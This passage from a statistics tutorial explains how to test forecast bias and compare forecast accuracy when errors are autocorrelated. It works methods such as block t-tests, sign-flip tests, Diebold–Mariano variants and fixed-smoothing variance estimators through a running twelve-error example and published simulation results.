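The adjustment works well only when the true effective sample size is above about 30, which few forecast records reach. When Zwiers and von Storch used the true effective sample size instead of an estimate, the test rejected too rarely, at a rate of 2.2% with 15 observations and ρ = 0.6. They therefore suggest that an analyst with a short record use an effective sample size known to be no larger than the true one. A rejection is then trustworthy, but the test will miss many real biases.

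The effective sample size depends on the statistic as well as the record, as the different values of V for the t-test and the sign test show.

For short records, Zwiers and von Storch simulated critical values for the ordinary t-statistic, indexed by the number of observations and the estimated autocorrelation at lag 1. When that estimate is 0.5, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a t-statistic of 10.4 with ten observations and 9.8 with fifteen. The 3.07 from the twelve-error record would not be significant even at the 20% level. These critical values are probably too strict for this record, because the simulations gave equal weight to every ρ between 0 and 1, whereas a two-month overlap cannot produce an autocorrelation above 0.5.

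Using the ordinary test only when a check finds no autocorrelation can still produce many false positives. Toothaker and colleagues simulated studies of one person observed ten times in each of four phases, and compared the phase means with an F-test only if no phase had significant autocorrelation. When the lag-1 autocorrelation was about 0.28, 934 of 1,000 records met this condition, and the F-test found a false difference in 63% of them. When it was about 0.87, only 131 records met the condition, and the F-test found a false difference in nearly all of them.

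Checking for autocorrelation first does not protect the test, because the check has little power in short records and the autocorrelation it misses still distorts the result. The twelve-error record would pass at the 5% level, since its estimated autocorrelation is 0.50 and estimates from twelve independent errors usually fall within about 0.57 of zero. An analyst who checked first would therefore still report the signed-rank p-value of 0.016.

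### Splitting the record into subseries

The simplest way to avoid estimating autocorrelation is to discard the observations that cause it. Zwiers and von Storch describe climate scientists keeping only daily temperatures that are about five days apart, which produces a valid test but loses most of the data. The errors of an optimal forecast made h periods ahead need to be h periods apart.

Diebold and Lopez build a test that keeps every observation. The analyst splits the record into h subseries, each containing every h-th error, runs the sign or signed-rank test on each at level α/h, and rejects the null hypothesis if any of these tests rejects. The subseries are correlated with each other, but by the Bonferroni bound, the chance that at least one of the h tests rejects a true null is still at most the sum of their individual chances, which is α.

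With a horizon of two months, the twelve-error record splits into odd and even dates:

odd dates: 9, 12, 4, 6, −5, −3
even dates: 11, 8, 10, −1, 2, 7.

In the odd-date series, the two negative errors have ranks 1 and 3, and 14 of the 64 sign patterns are at least as extreme, so p = 0.219. In the even-date series, the only negative error has rank 1, and 4 of the 64 patterns are at least as extreme, so p = 0.0625. Rejecting at the 5% level overall requires a p-value of 0.025 or less, and neither series gives one.

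The procedure could not have rejected even if all twelve errors were large and positive, because six errors cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/64, or 0.031. It needs at least seven errors in each subseries, which means 14 months for forecasts two months ahead. At longer horizons the subseries are shorter and the required p-value is smaller, so monthly forecasts need at least 48 errors at a horizon of six months and 108, or nine years, at a horizon of a year.

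An analyst could instead run t-tests on the subseries, since the t-test has no minimum p-value. On this record the p-values are 0.22 for the odd dates and 0.024 for the even dates. The second is just below 0.025, so the procedure would reject. This rejection is fragile because it relies on six errors being roughly normal, and an analyst who switched to the t-test after seeing the signed-rank p-values would be choosing the test by its result.

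Diebold and Lopez note that the Bonferroni procedure is conservative even in long records. The critical value for a standardized score rises from 1.96 to 2.24 with two subseries and to 2.87 with twelve. The analyst can instead test just one subseries at the full level α, but must choose it in advance, since the odd and even dates here give quite different p-values.

The information lost by using one subseries depends on the source of the correlation. For naive forecasts of a random walk two months ahead, the six odd-date errors contain twelve different shocks, and the full record of twelve errors contains thirteen. The variance of the mean is therefore only 4% higher for the six errors than for all twelve. If the overlap is weaker, so that neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.25, dropping every second error raises the variance of the mean by more than a third.

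The method assumes that errors at least h dates apart are independent. A slow-reacting forecaster or a change in the market would violate this assumption, and the odd-date errors, which decline from 9 and 12 to −5 and −3, may violate it. DelSole and Tippett had the same problem when they used the sign test to compare climate models. They tried skipping months, applying Bonferroni corrections and removing the autocorrelation with a fitted model. Some forecast errors were still correlated after twelve months, and the choice of correction changed which model seemed better.

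They decided to run the sign test on all the months regardless. They describe it as a test of the null hypothesis that each comparison is an independent fair coin toss. They argue that a rejection is useful even if serial correlation caused it, because a forecast that has recently been more accurate will probably be more accurate again and should get more weight. This argument is reasonable for someone combining forecasts, who can act on a persistent lead. But a rejection doesn't show that one forecast is better in the long run, since two equally good forecasts could each have long runs of wins.

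### Testing the means of blocks

An analyst can also keep neighbouring errors together in blocks instead of spreading them across subseries. A long enough block of consecutive months contains most of the dependence, so the averages of different blocks are nearly independent. *t-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2010) proposes dividing the record into q consecutive blocks of about equal length, averaging each block, and running an ordinary t-test on the q averages with q − 1 degrees of freedom. The method requires no estimate of the autocorrelation, because the spread of the block averages reflects it.

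Dividing the twelve-error record into four blocks of three months gives block means of 10.67, 7.33, 0 and 2. Their average is 5, their standard deviation is 4.88 and their standard error is 2.44, so t = 2.05. This is below the 3.18 needed to reject in a two-sided t test at the 5% level with three degrees of freedom. The table shows the result for every way of dividing the record into equal blocks of at least two months.

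| Blocks | Months per block | t | Needed at the 5% level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.25 | 12.71 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.77 | 4.30 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.05 | 3.18 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 0.049 |

With six blocks, the test narrowly rejects the null hypothesis, but six is a poor choice for this record. The six means are 10, 10, 7, 2.5, −1.5 and 2, and their estimated autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.59, so two-month blocks have not removed the dependence. The result also depends on where the blocks begin. Starting with the second month and dropping the first and last errors leaves five two-month blocks, and t falls to 1.64, below the critical value of 2.78.

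Ibragimov and Müller prove that any rule gaining power by using more blocks when the record looks well behaved must reject a true null hypothesis too often for some other process the analyst meant to allow for. The number of blocks is an assumption about how quickly the dependence fades, so the analyst should choose it before looking at the forecast errors.

The block length needed depends partly on the forecast horizon. For naive forecasts of a random walk two months ahead, the means of neighbouring blocks have a correlation of 0.17 with two-month blocks and 0.10 with three-month blocks. For forecasts a year ahead, the blocks must be about two years long to reduce the correlation to 0.10, so eight blocks would require sixteen years of monthly forecasts. If the errors follow a first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.5, the correlation between the means of three-month blocks is 0.28.

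Small correlations between block means do limited harm. Ibragimov and Müller calculated that with four blocks of equal variance, the false rejection rate of a 5% test exceeds 7.5% only if the correlation between neighbouring block means is above about 0.18. The test is more sensitive to this correlation when there are more blocks.

The method also requires the block means to be roughly normal, which is plausible if each one averages many errors and less so if it averages three. The blocks can have different variances, which matters for forecasts because a year of market turmoil can produce much larger errors than the years around it. Bakirov and Székely proved that for independent normal observations with the same mean, a two-sided t-test at the 5% level never rejects a true null more than 5% of the time, however much the variances differ. Their theorem also formally justifies a method that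 finance researchers have used since a 1973 paper by Eugene Fama and James MacBeth, who fitted a separate regression for each period and ran a t-test on the coefficients.

Ibragimov and Müller tested the method in simulated regressions with 128 observations. With ρ = 0.9 in both the errors and the explanatory variables, the test rejected a true null 5.1% of the time with four blocks, 6.1% with eight and 7.8% with sixteen. These results may be somewhat better than a test of a mean would achieve, because these regressions also had unequal variances across blocks, which makes the test more conservative.

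Using few blocks reduces the test's power. Compared with a test that uses the true variance of the mean, the block test loses up to 32 percentage points of power with four blocks, 13 with eight and 5.8 with sixteen. Adding months without adding blocks reduces the noise in each block mean but does not make up for this loss.

The test also has low power against a bias that changes over time, because it treats differences between blocks as noise. If the true bias in four successive periods were 10.67, 7.33, 0 and 2, the t-statistic would approach 2.05 as the periods grew longer. Even with very long periods, the test would not reject at the 5% level, although the forecast was never too high on average in any period.

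In their software package, Shin and Schor apply the block test to forecasts of current-quarter growth in American output, comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. A Diebold–Mariano test that ignores autocorrelation gives a statistic of 2.79 and rejects equal accuracy. With five blocks of eight quarters, the block test gives 2.15, below the critical value of 2.78, so it does not reject. The package uses two blocks by default, which raises the critical value to 12.71, so an analyst who accepts the default will rarely reject equal accuracy. Shin and Schor also use simulations to compare the block test with tests that estimate the long-run variance, the main alternative when a record is too short to divide into many blocks.

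### Flipping the signs of blocks

The signed-rank test computes its p-value by flipping the signs of individual errors, which breaks up runs and makes long ones look rarer than they are. Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, instead flip the signs of all the errors in a block together, which preserves the dependence within the block.

The calculation follows Luger's label-swapping test but uses the q block means instead of single differentials. The analyst can use either the absolute t-statistic or the absolute sum. Both rank the 2^q sign patterns in the same order, because flipping signs does not change the sum of the squared block means.

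For the six two-month blocks, the means of 10, 10, 7, 2.5, −1.5 and 2 sum to 30. Making the −1.5 positive raises the sum to 33, and every other pattern of signs gives a sum below 30. Counting the mirror images, 4 of the 64 patterns have a sum at least 30 away from zero, so p = 0.0625. The t-test on the same six numbers gave 0.049. The two p-values fall on either side of 5%, but the evidence is practically the same.

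As with the signed-rank test, the number of patterns limits how small the p-value can be. With six blocks, the test rejects at the 5% level only if all six block means have the same sign, and with five or fewer it never rejects. The four three-month blocks in the twelve-error record give p = 0.25, because one of their means is zero and flipping its sign changes nothing. With eight blocks there are 256 patterns, and the test's size is close to 5%.

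*Randomization Inference*, a review by Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), explains that such tests can be exact in small samples if the transformation they use, here a change of signs, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. For block means, this holds if they are independent and each is symmetric about zero. Canay and colleagues show that approximate symmetry is enough in long records, because the average of many errors is roughly normal and therefore roughly symmetric, even if the errors are skewed. An average of two or three skewed errors may still be quite skewed, so the approximation may fail for blocks that short.

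In a supplement to their paper, Canay and colleagues simulated regressions on 100 observations, with ρ from 0 to 0.95. With eight blocks, the sign-flip test rejected a true null between 4.5% and 5.5% of the time, even when the variance changed halfway through the record or the errors had very heavy tails. The t-test on block means was also reliable, but rejected only about 3% to 4% of the time in most settings with unequal variances or heavy tails.

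The t-test's lower rejection rate can reduce its power. Canay and colleagues simulated eight independent normal block means, half with a standard deviation one-tenth that of the others. The sign-flip test detected small departures from zero more often than the t-test, but large ones slightly less often. When all eight had the same variance, the t-test was slightly better throughout. An analyst with eight or more blocks can therefore use either test, and the sign-flip test has the advantage when the record includes a volatile period. With four or five blocks, only the t-test can reject at the 5% level.

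## Tests on the mean that estimate the effect of autocorrelation

Splitting the twelve-error record into subseries or blocks leaves at most six numbers to test. The Diebold–Mariano test keeps all twelve errors and increases the standard error of their mean according to how strongly they are autocorrelated. The analyst must estimate that increase from the same twelve errors, and most later work on the test concerns how to make this estimate and how reliable it is.

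### The statistic

The autocovariance at lag k, written γₖ, is the autocorrelation at that lag multiplied by the variance γ₀. The long-run variance is the variance plus twice the sum of the autocovariances:

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …).

It equals γ₀ multiplied by the variance inflation V, and in a long record the variance of the mean is ω²/n. If d̄ is the average of the column and ω̂² an estimate of its long-run variance, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is

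DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the statistic is beyond ±1.96, the critical value from the normal distribution.

The column can hold forecast errors as well as loss differentials. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) describes the test as a t-test on a mean for dependent data. An early version in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (Diebold and Mariano, 1991) already allowed losses that treat positive and negative errors differently, as a shop's costs might.

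The calculations below use the twelve errors, so they test for bias. Halving each statistic gives the result for the comparison with the rival forecast that was always 5 units higher, because the mean of the squared-loss differentials in that comparison is half as many standard errors from zero.

### Adding up the overlapping lags

Diebold and Mariano based their estimate on the errors of an optimal forecast, which have no autocorrelation beyond lag h − 1. They added up the estimated autocovariances to that lag and stopped:

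ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁).

Each γ̂ₖ is the sum of the products of deviations k dates apart, divided by n. For the twelve errors, the squared deviations sum to 350 and the lag-1 products to 176, so γ̂₀ is 29.17 and γ̂₁ is 14.67. For forecasts two months ahead, the long-run variance includes autocovariances only up to lag 1, so it is 29.17 + 2 × 14.67 = 58.5. The standard error of the mean is √(58.5/12) = 2.21 and the statistic is 5/2.21 = 2.26. This exceeds 1.96, so the bias is significant under the original test (p = 0.024).

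Such an estimate can be negative, although a true long-run variance cannot. If twelve two-month-ahead errors alternate between 9 and 1, their variance is 16 and their lag-1 autocovariance is −14.67, so the estimate is 16 − 29.33 = −13.33, which has no real square root. Long horizons make this more likely because the formula includes more lags, and the estimated autocovariances of a short record are too low on average. If the twelve errors in the running record had come from a ten-month-ahead forecast, the estimate would be 2 and the statistic 12.2, and at eleven months the estimate would be −1.33.

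Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often the estimated long-run variance is negative. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 records of two equally accurate forecasts. The table gives the percentage of records with a negative estimate when the errors had no autocorrelation.

| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
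|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 21.7 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

Strong positive autocorrelation made negative estimates less common, but they still occurred in 12% of records with 16 forecasts at a horizon of six. Harvey and colleagues cite two published studies, with 18 and 24 forecasts five or six periods ahead, that also reported negative estimates.

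Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and so rejects the null hypothesis. They expected negative estimates to be rare. With 16 uncorrelated errors at a horizon of six, Harvey and colleagues found that this rule rejected a true null 34% of the time at a stated level of 10%. Never rejecting when the estimate is negative lowered the rate to 12%, and the highest rate under this second rule in any of their settings was about 16%.

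### The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction

David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that many forecasters now apply by default. It multiplies the statistic by a factor below 1,

DM* = DM × √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n],

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution.

The factor corrects for the fact that deviations from the sample mean tend to be smaller than deviations from the true mean. If the errors are independent with variance σ², each squared deviation averages σ²(1 − 1/n), and the product of the deviations on two different dates averages −σ²/n. Adding these up over the variance and the first h − 1 lags, the estimate averages σ² times the fraction under the square root. For twelve errors and a horizon of two, the fraction is 0.764, so the original formula understates the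 variance by nearly a quarter even without autocorrelation.

The square root of 0.764 is 0.874, and the statistic for the twelve errors falls from 2.26 to 1.98. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.20, the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. The test no longer rejects (p = 0.07). The corrected standard error is 5/1.98 = 2.53, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean error of

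5 ± 2.20 × 2.53, or −0.6 to 10.6.

For one-step-ahead forecasts, the corrected statistic is identical to the ordinary paired t-statistic. It therefore ignores autocorrelation, which is correct for an optimal forecast but not for one that reacts too slowly. The correction only rescales the statistic, so it cannot fix a negative variance estimate.

### Bartlett weights

Bartlett weights prevent negative estimates by giving less weight to longer lags. The analyst chooses a bandwidth M and calculates

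ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2Σ(1 − k/M)γ̂ₖ,

where the sum runs from lag 1 to lag M − 1. With a bandwidth of 3, the weights are 2/3 at lag 1, 1/3 at lag 2 and zero beyond. The alternating record above gives a positive estimate for every bandwidth below twelve, and no record can give a negative one.

A common rule, which Shin and Schor attribute to Newey and West, sets the bandwidth to 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded up. For twelve errors this gives 3. The lag-1 and lag-2 products sum to 176 and 105, so the estimate is

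(350 + 2 × (2/3 × 176 + 1/3 × 105))/12 = 54.6,

and the statistic is 2.34. The estimate is smaller than the original 58.5 although it includes another positive autocovariance, because it counts only two thirds of the autocovariance at lag 1. Bartlett weights therefore understate positive autocorrelation when the bandwidth is small. A larger bandwidth reduces that bias, but it adds autocovariances that a short record estimates very imprecisely.

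### Allowing for error in the estimate

Using the critical value of 1.96 means treating the estimated long-run variance as the true one. This is justified in the limit, because the estimate converges on the true value as the record grows and the bandwidth becomes a negligible fraction of its length. A record of 12 errors with a bandwidth of 5 is far from those conditions.

Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) instead held the ratio b = M/n fixed as the record grew. The estimate then stays random however long the record is, and the statistic follows a distribution with fatter tails than the normal. The reasoning resembles that behind Student's t distribution, which allows for error in an estimated standard deviation. For Bartlett weights, the critical value of a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

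1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

This approach, known as fixed-b, is one kind of fixed-smoothing inference. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, give an example with 128 forecasts and a bandwidth of 5, where the critical value is 2.08. When the bandwidth equals the number of forecasts, b is 1 and the critical value rises to 4.81.

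Larger bandwidths become usable once the critical value allows for their noise. The default in Shin and Schor's software is 1.3√n rounded up, a rule that Lazarus and colleagues (2018) chose to balance false rejections against lost power. For the twelve errors the rule gives 5. The weights are then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimate is 64.5 and the statistic is 2.16. With b = 5/12, the critical value is 3.23, so the test does not reject. It would not reject at the 10% level either, where the critical value is 2.59. The standard error is √(64.5/12) = 2.32, and the 95% interval for the mean error is

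5 ± 3.23 × 2.32, or −2.5 to 12.5.

The variance estimates of 58.5 and 64.5 are close. Most of the extra width of this interval comes from the larger critical value.

### Estimating the variance from slow waves

Another family of estimators uses waves instead of summing autocovariances. Any record can be broken down into its mean and a set of waves, ranging from slow ones that complete one cycle over the whole record to fast ones that alternate from month to month. Independent errors have the same expected variance in every wave. Positively autocorrelated errors vary more in the slow waves, because they tend to stay above or below average for long runs. The mean is like an infinitely slow wave, so the slowest waves in the record are the best guide to how much the mean would vary.

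The equal-weighted cosine estimator averages the squared sizes of the B slowest cosine waves:

λⱼ = √(2/n) Σ d(t) cos[πj(t − ½)/n], ω̂² = (λ₁² + … + λ_B²)/B.

The statistic then has approximately a t distribution with B degrees of freedom, so the critical value comes from a t table. Lazarus and colleagues recommend setting B to 0.4n^(2/3), rounded down, which is 2 for the twelve errors. The slowest wave falls from the start of the record to the end. Its squared size is 183.7, more than half of the total squared deviation of 350, because the errors are high early on and low later. The next wave completes one full cycle, and its squared size is only 6.8. The average of the two squared sizes is 95.2, which gives a statistic of 1.77, below the critical value of 4.30. The critical value is so high because an average of only two numbers, here very far apart, is an imprecise estimate of the variance.

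The weighted periodogram estimator, which Coroneo and Iacone recommend, uses complete cycles only and measures each with a sine and a cosine together:

Aⱼ = (1/n){[Σ d(t) cos(2πjt/n)]² + [Σ d(t) sin(2πjt/n)]²}, ω̂² = (A₁ + … + Aₘ)/m.

Each frequency contributes two degrees of freedom, so the statistic has approximately a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Their rule sets m to the cube root of n, rounded down. For the twelve errors, m is 2, the values at the two frequencies are 118.7 and 17.6, and the estimate is their average, 68.2. The statistic is 2.10, below the 5% critical value of 2.78 (p = 0.10).

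The table compares the methods on the twelve errors. The critical values are for two-sided tests at the 5% level, and the intervals are 95% intervals for the mean error.

| Method | Statistic | Critical value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test ignoring autocorrelation | 3.07 | 2.20 | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 2.26 | 1.96 | 0.7 to 9.3 |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 1.98 | 2.20 | −0.6 to 10.6 |
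| Bartlett, bandwidth 3, normal critical value | 2.34 | 1.96 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| Bartlett, bandwidth 5, fixed-smoothing | 2.16 | 3.23 | −2.5 to 12.5 |
| Cosine, two waves | 1.77 | 4.30 | −7.1 to 17.1 |
| Weighted periodogram, two frequencies | 2.10 | 2.78 | −1.6 to 11.6 |

The estimated bias is 5 in every row, and the methods differ only in how they assess its uncertainty. Apart from the t-test, only the original test and the Bartlett test with a normal critical value reject the null hypothesis, and both ignore the error in estimating the variance from twelve numbers.

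### How often the tests reject a true null

Shin and Schor simulated the tests on forecasts of an artificial series. One forecaster always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average over a window of the most recent 25 to 175 values. They set the mean of the series so that both forecasters have the same expected squared error. The averages for neighbouring dates share most of their window, so the loss differentials can be autocorrelated far beyond lag h − 1. Shin and Schor ran 5,000 replications of each design. The table gives the percentage of false rejections at a stated level of 5% with 75 forecasts, averaged over four window lengths.

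| Method | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Bartlett, Newey–West bandwidth, normal critical value | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Bartlett, larger bandwidth, normal critical value | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| Bartlett, larger bandwidth, fixed-smoothing | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Cosine | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

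The two rows with the larger bandwidth use the same statistic and differ only in the critical value. Increasing the bandwidth without changing the critical value made the test worse at short horizons. In a second design, the differentials had no autocorrelation beyond lag h − 1, which should have helped the original test. At horizon 12 it still rejected 15.5% of the time, against 4.8% for the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test.

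A test that rejects less often might also miss more real differences. To check this, Shin and Schor gave every test the critical value that produced exactly 5% false rejections in the simulations, then counted rejections when one forecaster was better. With 75 forecasts at horizon 12, this size-corrected power was 6.6% for the original test and 6.8% for the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test. Fixed smoothing did not reduce power there, but both tests had very little. The comparison with 1,000 one-step forecasts is more informative, with power of 80.6% for the fixed-smoothing test and 75.1% for the original.

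Harvey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for shorter records and recommend the weighted periodogram for forecasts more than one step ahead. With 16 to 64 forecasts, its false rejection rate at the 10% level stayed between 8.5% and 11.8%. With only eight forecasts, long horizons and strong autocorrelation, the rate reached 24% with two frequencies, and they advise using one frequency in that case.

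For one-step forecasts they prefer the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold test, which detected a large difference in 71% of records of eight forecasts, compared with 56% for the periodogram with two frequencies. But their one-step errors were independent by construction, so this advice holds only if the forecast errors are not autocorrelated.

### A survey of forecasters over forty quarters

The choice of test can matter a lot, as it does for 40 quarters of output-growth forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The five-block test did not reject equal accuracy for these forecasts, and Shin and Schor also ran the other tests on them.

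| Method | Statistic | Critical value at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 |
| Bartlett, bandwidth 4, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| Bartlett, bandwidth 9, fixed-smoothing | 2.26 | 2.64 |
| Cosine, four waves | 1.83 | 2.78 |
| Weighted periodogram, three frequencies | 1.98 | 2.45 |

The three standard tests reject equal accuracy, but none of the fixed-smoothing tests does. The two Bartlett statistics are almost equal, so the tests disagree because their critical values differ. Shin and Schor suggest that size distortion may explain the standard tests' rejections and advise following the fixed-smoothing results. Those results give weaker evidence for the survey, though the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test and the periodogram test would both reject at the 10% level.

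Coroneo and Iacone traced a similar disagreement to autocorrelation. For the survey's current-quarter unemployment forecasts over the same ten years, the original statistic was 2.83 and the Bartlett statistic was 1.81. The original test used only the ordinary variance, as it does for any forecast without overlap, but the loss differentials had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.67. Most of this autocorrelation came from the no-change forecast, whose errors had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.70, compared with 0.26 for the survey's errors.

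### Rivals with very persistent errors

Naive benchmarks often have persistent errors because they react slowly, or not at all, to changes in the series. A forecast that always predicts 2% inflation will be too high for years if inflation stays at 1%. The loss differential is then persistent too, even when the other forecast is good.

Coroneo and Iacone's 2025 paper shows that fixed smoothing no longer keeps the test reliable when persistence is strong relative to the length of the record. In their simulations, the outcome is the sum of a constant, a predictor x and noise. One forecast uses only x and the other uses only the constant, so the second forecast's errors are nearly as persistent as x. They varied φ, the lag-1 autocorrelation of x, and simulated 10,000 records of 50 forecasts for each value. The table gives rejection percentages for the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test with a bandwidth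 of 7, first for equally accurate forecasts and then for forecasts whose mean squared errors differ by 1.

| φ | Equal accuracy | One forecast better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 81.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| 0.95 | 38.0 | 34.3 |
| 0.99 | 71.0 | 70.6 |

From φ = 0.8 upwards, the test rejects at least as often when the forecasts are equally accurate as when one is better, so a rejection is not evidence that their accuracy differs. The average of a very persistent differential over 50 dates depends mostly on where the differential happened to drift. At moderate persistence, the main problem is lost power. The test can therefore be less likely to reject equal accuracy when comparing a forecast with a poor benchmark than with a rival that is nearly as good.

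One example uses 44 quarters of euro-area inflation, from 2010 to 2020. For forecasts two quarters ahead, a simple autoregression had a mean squared error of 0.35, compared with 1.42 for a constant forecast of 2%. The difference was significant at the 5% level in the Bartlett test with a bandwidth of 6, which gave a statistic of 2.50, but not in the periodogram test with three frequencies, which gave 2.24. The loss differentials had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.83, so neither result is very reliable.

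Coroneo and Iacone suggest first running a unit-root test on the loss differentials. Its null hypothesis is that the series wanders like a random walk instead of returning to a fixed mean. If the test fails to reject this, the Diebold–Mariano test may be unreliable. However, unit-root tests have low power in short records, so they can fail to reject even when the series does return to a fixed mean. It also helps to plot the differentials and to include a second rival forecast that responds to recent data.

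*On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* proves that if an analyst allows for every stationary first-order autoregression, however persistent, then in most cases the common robust tests have a size of 1, a worst-case power of 0, or both. This holds at any sample size. Every test in this section, whichever estimator it uses, therefore assumes that the autocorrelation is not too strong for the length of the record.

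### Bootstrap critical values

A bootstrap test finds the critical value by simulating from the observed data instead of using a formula. *On a Bootstrap Test for Forecast Evaluations* (Vávra, 2015) presents one for comparing two forecasts.

1. Fit a vector autoregression to the two error series, which predicts each forecast's next error from past errors of both.
2. Draw the residuals at random, keeping the two residuals for each date together, and feed them through the fitted equations to produce a pair of artificial error series.
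3. Rescale the artificial series so that both forecasts have the same mean squared error, which makes the null hypothesis true.
4. Calculate the Diebold–Mariano statistic on the artificial series.
5. Repeat the drawing, rescaling and calculation many times, and take the critical values from the resulting statistics.

Vávra simulated 1,000 records for each setting at a stated level of 10%. With 50 forecasts and an error autocorrelation of 0.8, the standard test rejected a true null 32% of the time and the bootstrap test 10%. With 200 forecasts, the rates were 19% and 9%. The bootstrap test rejected false nulls less often than the standard test, partly because the standard test rejected too often even when the null was true.

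Coroneo and Iacone describe a simpler bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen blocks of consecutive loss differentials until the artificial record is as long as the real one. It then subtracts the real record's mean from the artificial mean, so that the null hypothesis holds. In their simulations, its rejection rate under the null was about as close to the stated level as that of fixed smoothing, and its power was similar.

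Neither bootstrap suits a record of twelve months. Vávra's equations need six coefficients even with a single lag. Coroneo and Iacone's rule for the block length gives blocks of one or two months, which can reproduce a run of seven positive errors only by chance. Fixed-smoothing critical values need only a formula or a t table, so they are more practical for short records.

### Weather forecasts and changing variance

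In meteorology, *Testing the tests* (Gilleland, Hering and colleagues, 2018) used simulated forecasts to compare two-sample and paired t-tests, normal tests, a normal test with a variance inflation factor, several bootstraps and the Hering–Genton test. The Hering–Genton test is a Diebold–Mariano test that fits a smooth exponential curve to the estimated autocovariances and sums its values to estimate the variance, which avoids negative estimates. It was the most robust both to autocorrelation and to correlation between the two forecasts. The bootstraps that allowed for autocorrelation also did well, but only in large samples.

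Amanda Hering, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to devise the winning test. The result may not carry over to short records. Harvey and colleagues tried the same variance estimator on records of 8 to 64 forecasts and found that it did no better than the best of the other methods.

Harvey and colleagues point out that when volatility changes over time and large errors cluster together, the loss differentials gain extra autocorrelation, so stopping at lag h − 1 leaves some of it out. A volatile period can also hide a steady difference in accuracy by inflating the standard error for the whole record. In *Tests for equal forecast accuracy under heteroskedasticity*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) propose two versions of the Diebold–Mariano test that estimate how the variance of the differentials changes over time. These tests can be more powerful when the variance changes, and they gave stronger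 evidence of differences between forecasts of the dollar–sterling exchange rate. Estimating a changing variance takes more data than estimating a constant one, so twelve errors are too few.

### Showing that the bandwidth did not decide the result

An analyst who tries several bandwidths and reports only the one that rejects will reject too often, whatever critical values the test uses. It is better to choose a bandwidth rule before seeing the errors, report its result as the main one, and then show the results for the other bandwidths. The results for the twelve errors, with Bartlett weights and fixed-smoothing critical values at the 5% level, are as follows.

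| Bandwidth | Statistic | Critical value | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.21 | yes |
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.46 | yes |
| 3 | 2.34 | 2.72 | no |
| 4 | 2.22 | 2.98 | no |
| 5 | 2.16 | 3.23 | no |
| 6 | 2.16 | 3.48 | no |
| 12 | 2.75 | 4.81 | no |

The statistic rises again at long bandwidths because the deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, which lowers the estimated variance. The critical value rises faster, so the test fails to reject at every bandwidth from 3 to 12, not only at the chosen value of 5. A bandwidth of 1 ignores autocorrelation, and a bandwidth of 2 counts only half of the lag-1 autocovariance, although two-month-ahead forecasts necessarily overlap at that lag.

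Shin and Schor's software plots whether the test rejects at each bandwidth, along with estimates of the excess false rejections and the loss of power. It obtains these estimates by simulating from a time-series model fitted to the loss differentials. In the output-growth example, the test rejects only at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3. For unemployment forecasts four quarters ahead, it rejects at every bandwidth in 1987 to 1996, but only at a bandwidth of 1 in 1997 to 2006. The estimates depend on the fitted model, which is unreliable when the record is very short. The test decisions don't depend on that model and can be reported in a small table.

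## Effect sizes when the record is short

Changing the bandwidth changes whether the test rejects on the twelve-error record, but the estimated bias is 5 at every bandwidth. That estimate is an effect size, which measures how large a bias or a difference in accuracy is. A p-value depends on the effect size, the spread of the errors and the length of the record. If the errors are independent, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.64, the t-test p-value is 0.08 for six months of errors, 0.011 for twelve and 0.0002 for twenty-four.

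Effects of similar size can have very different p-values. In Siegert and colleagues' 17-year comparison of summer temperature forecasts, starting the forecasts from the actual soil and snow conditions raised their correlation with observations by 0.42 in eastern Asia (p = 0.053) and by 0.41 in northeastern Brazil (p < 0.001).

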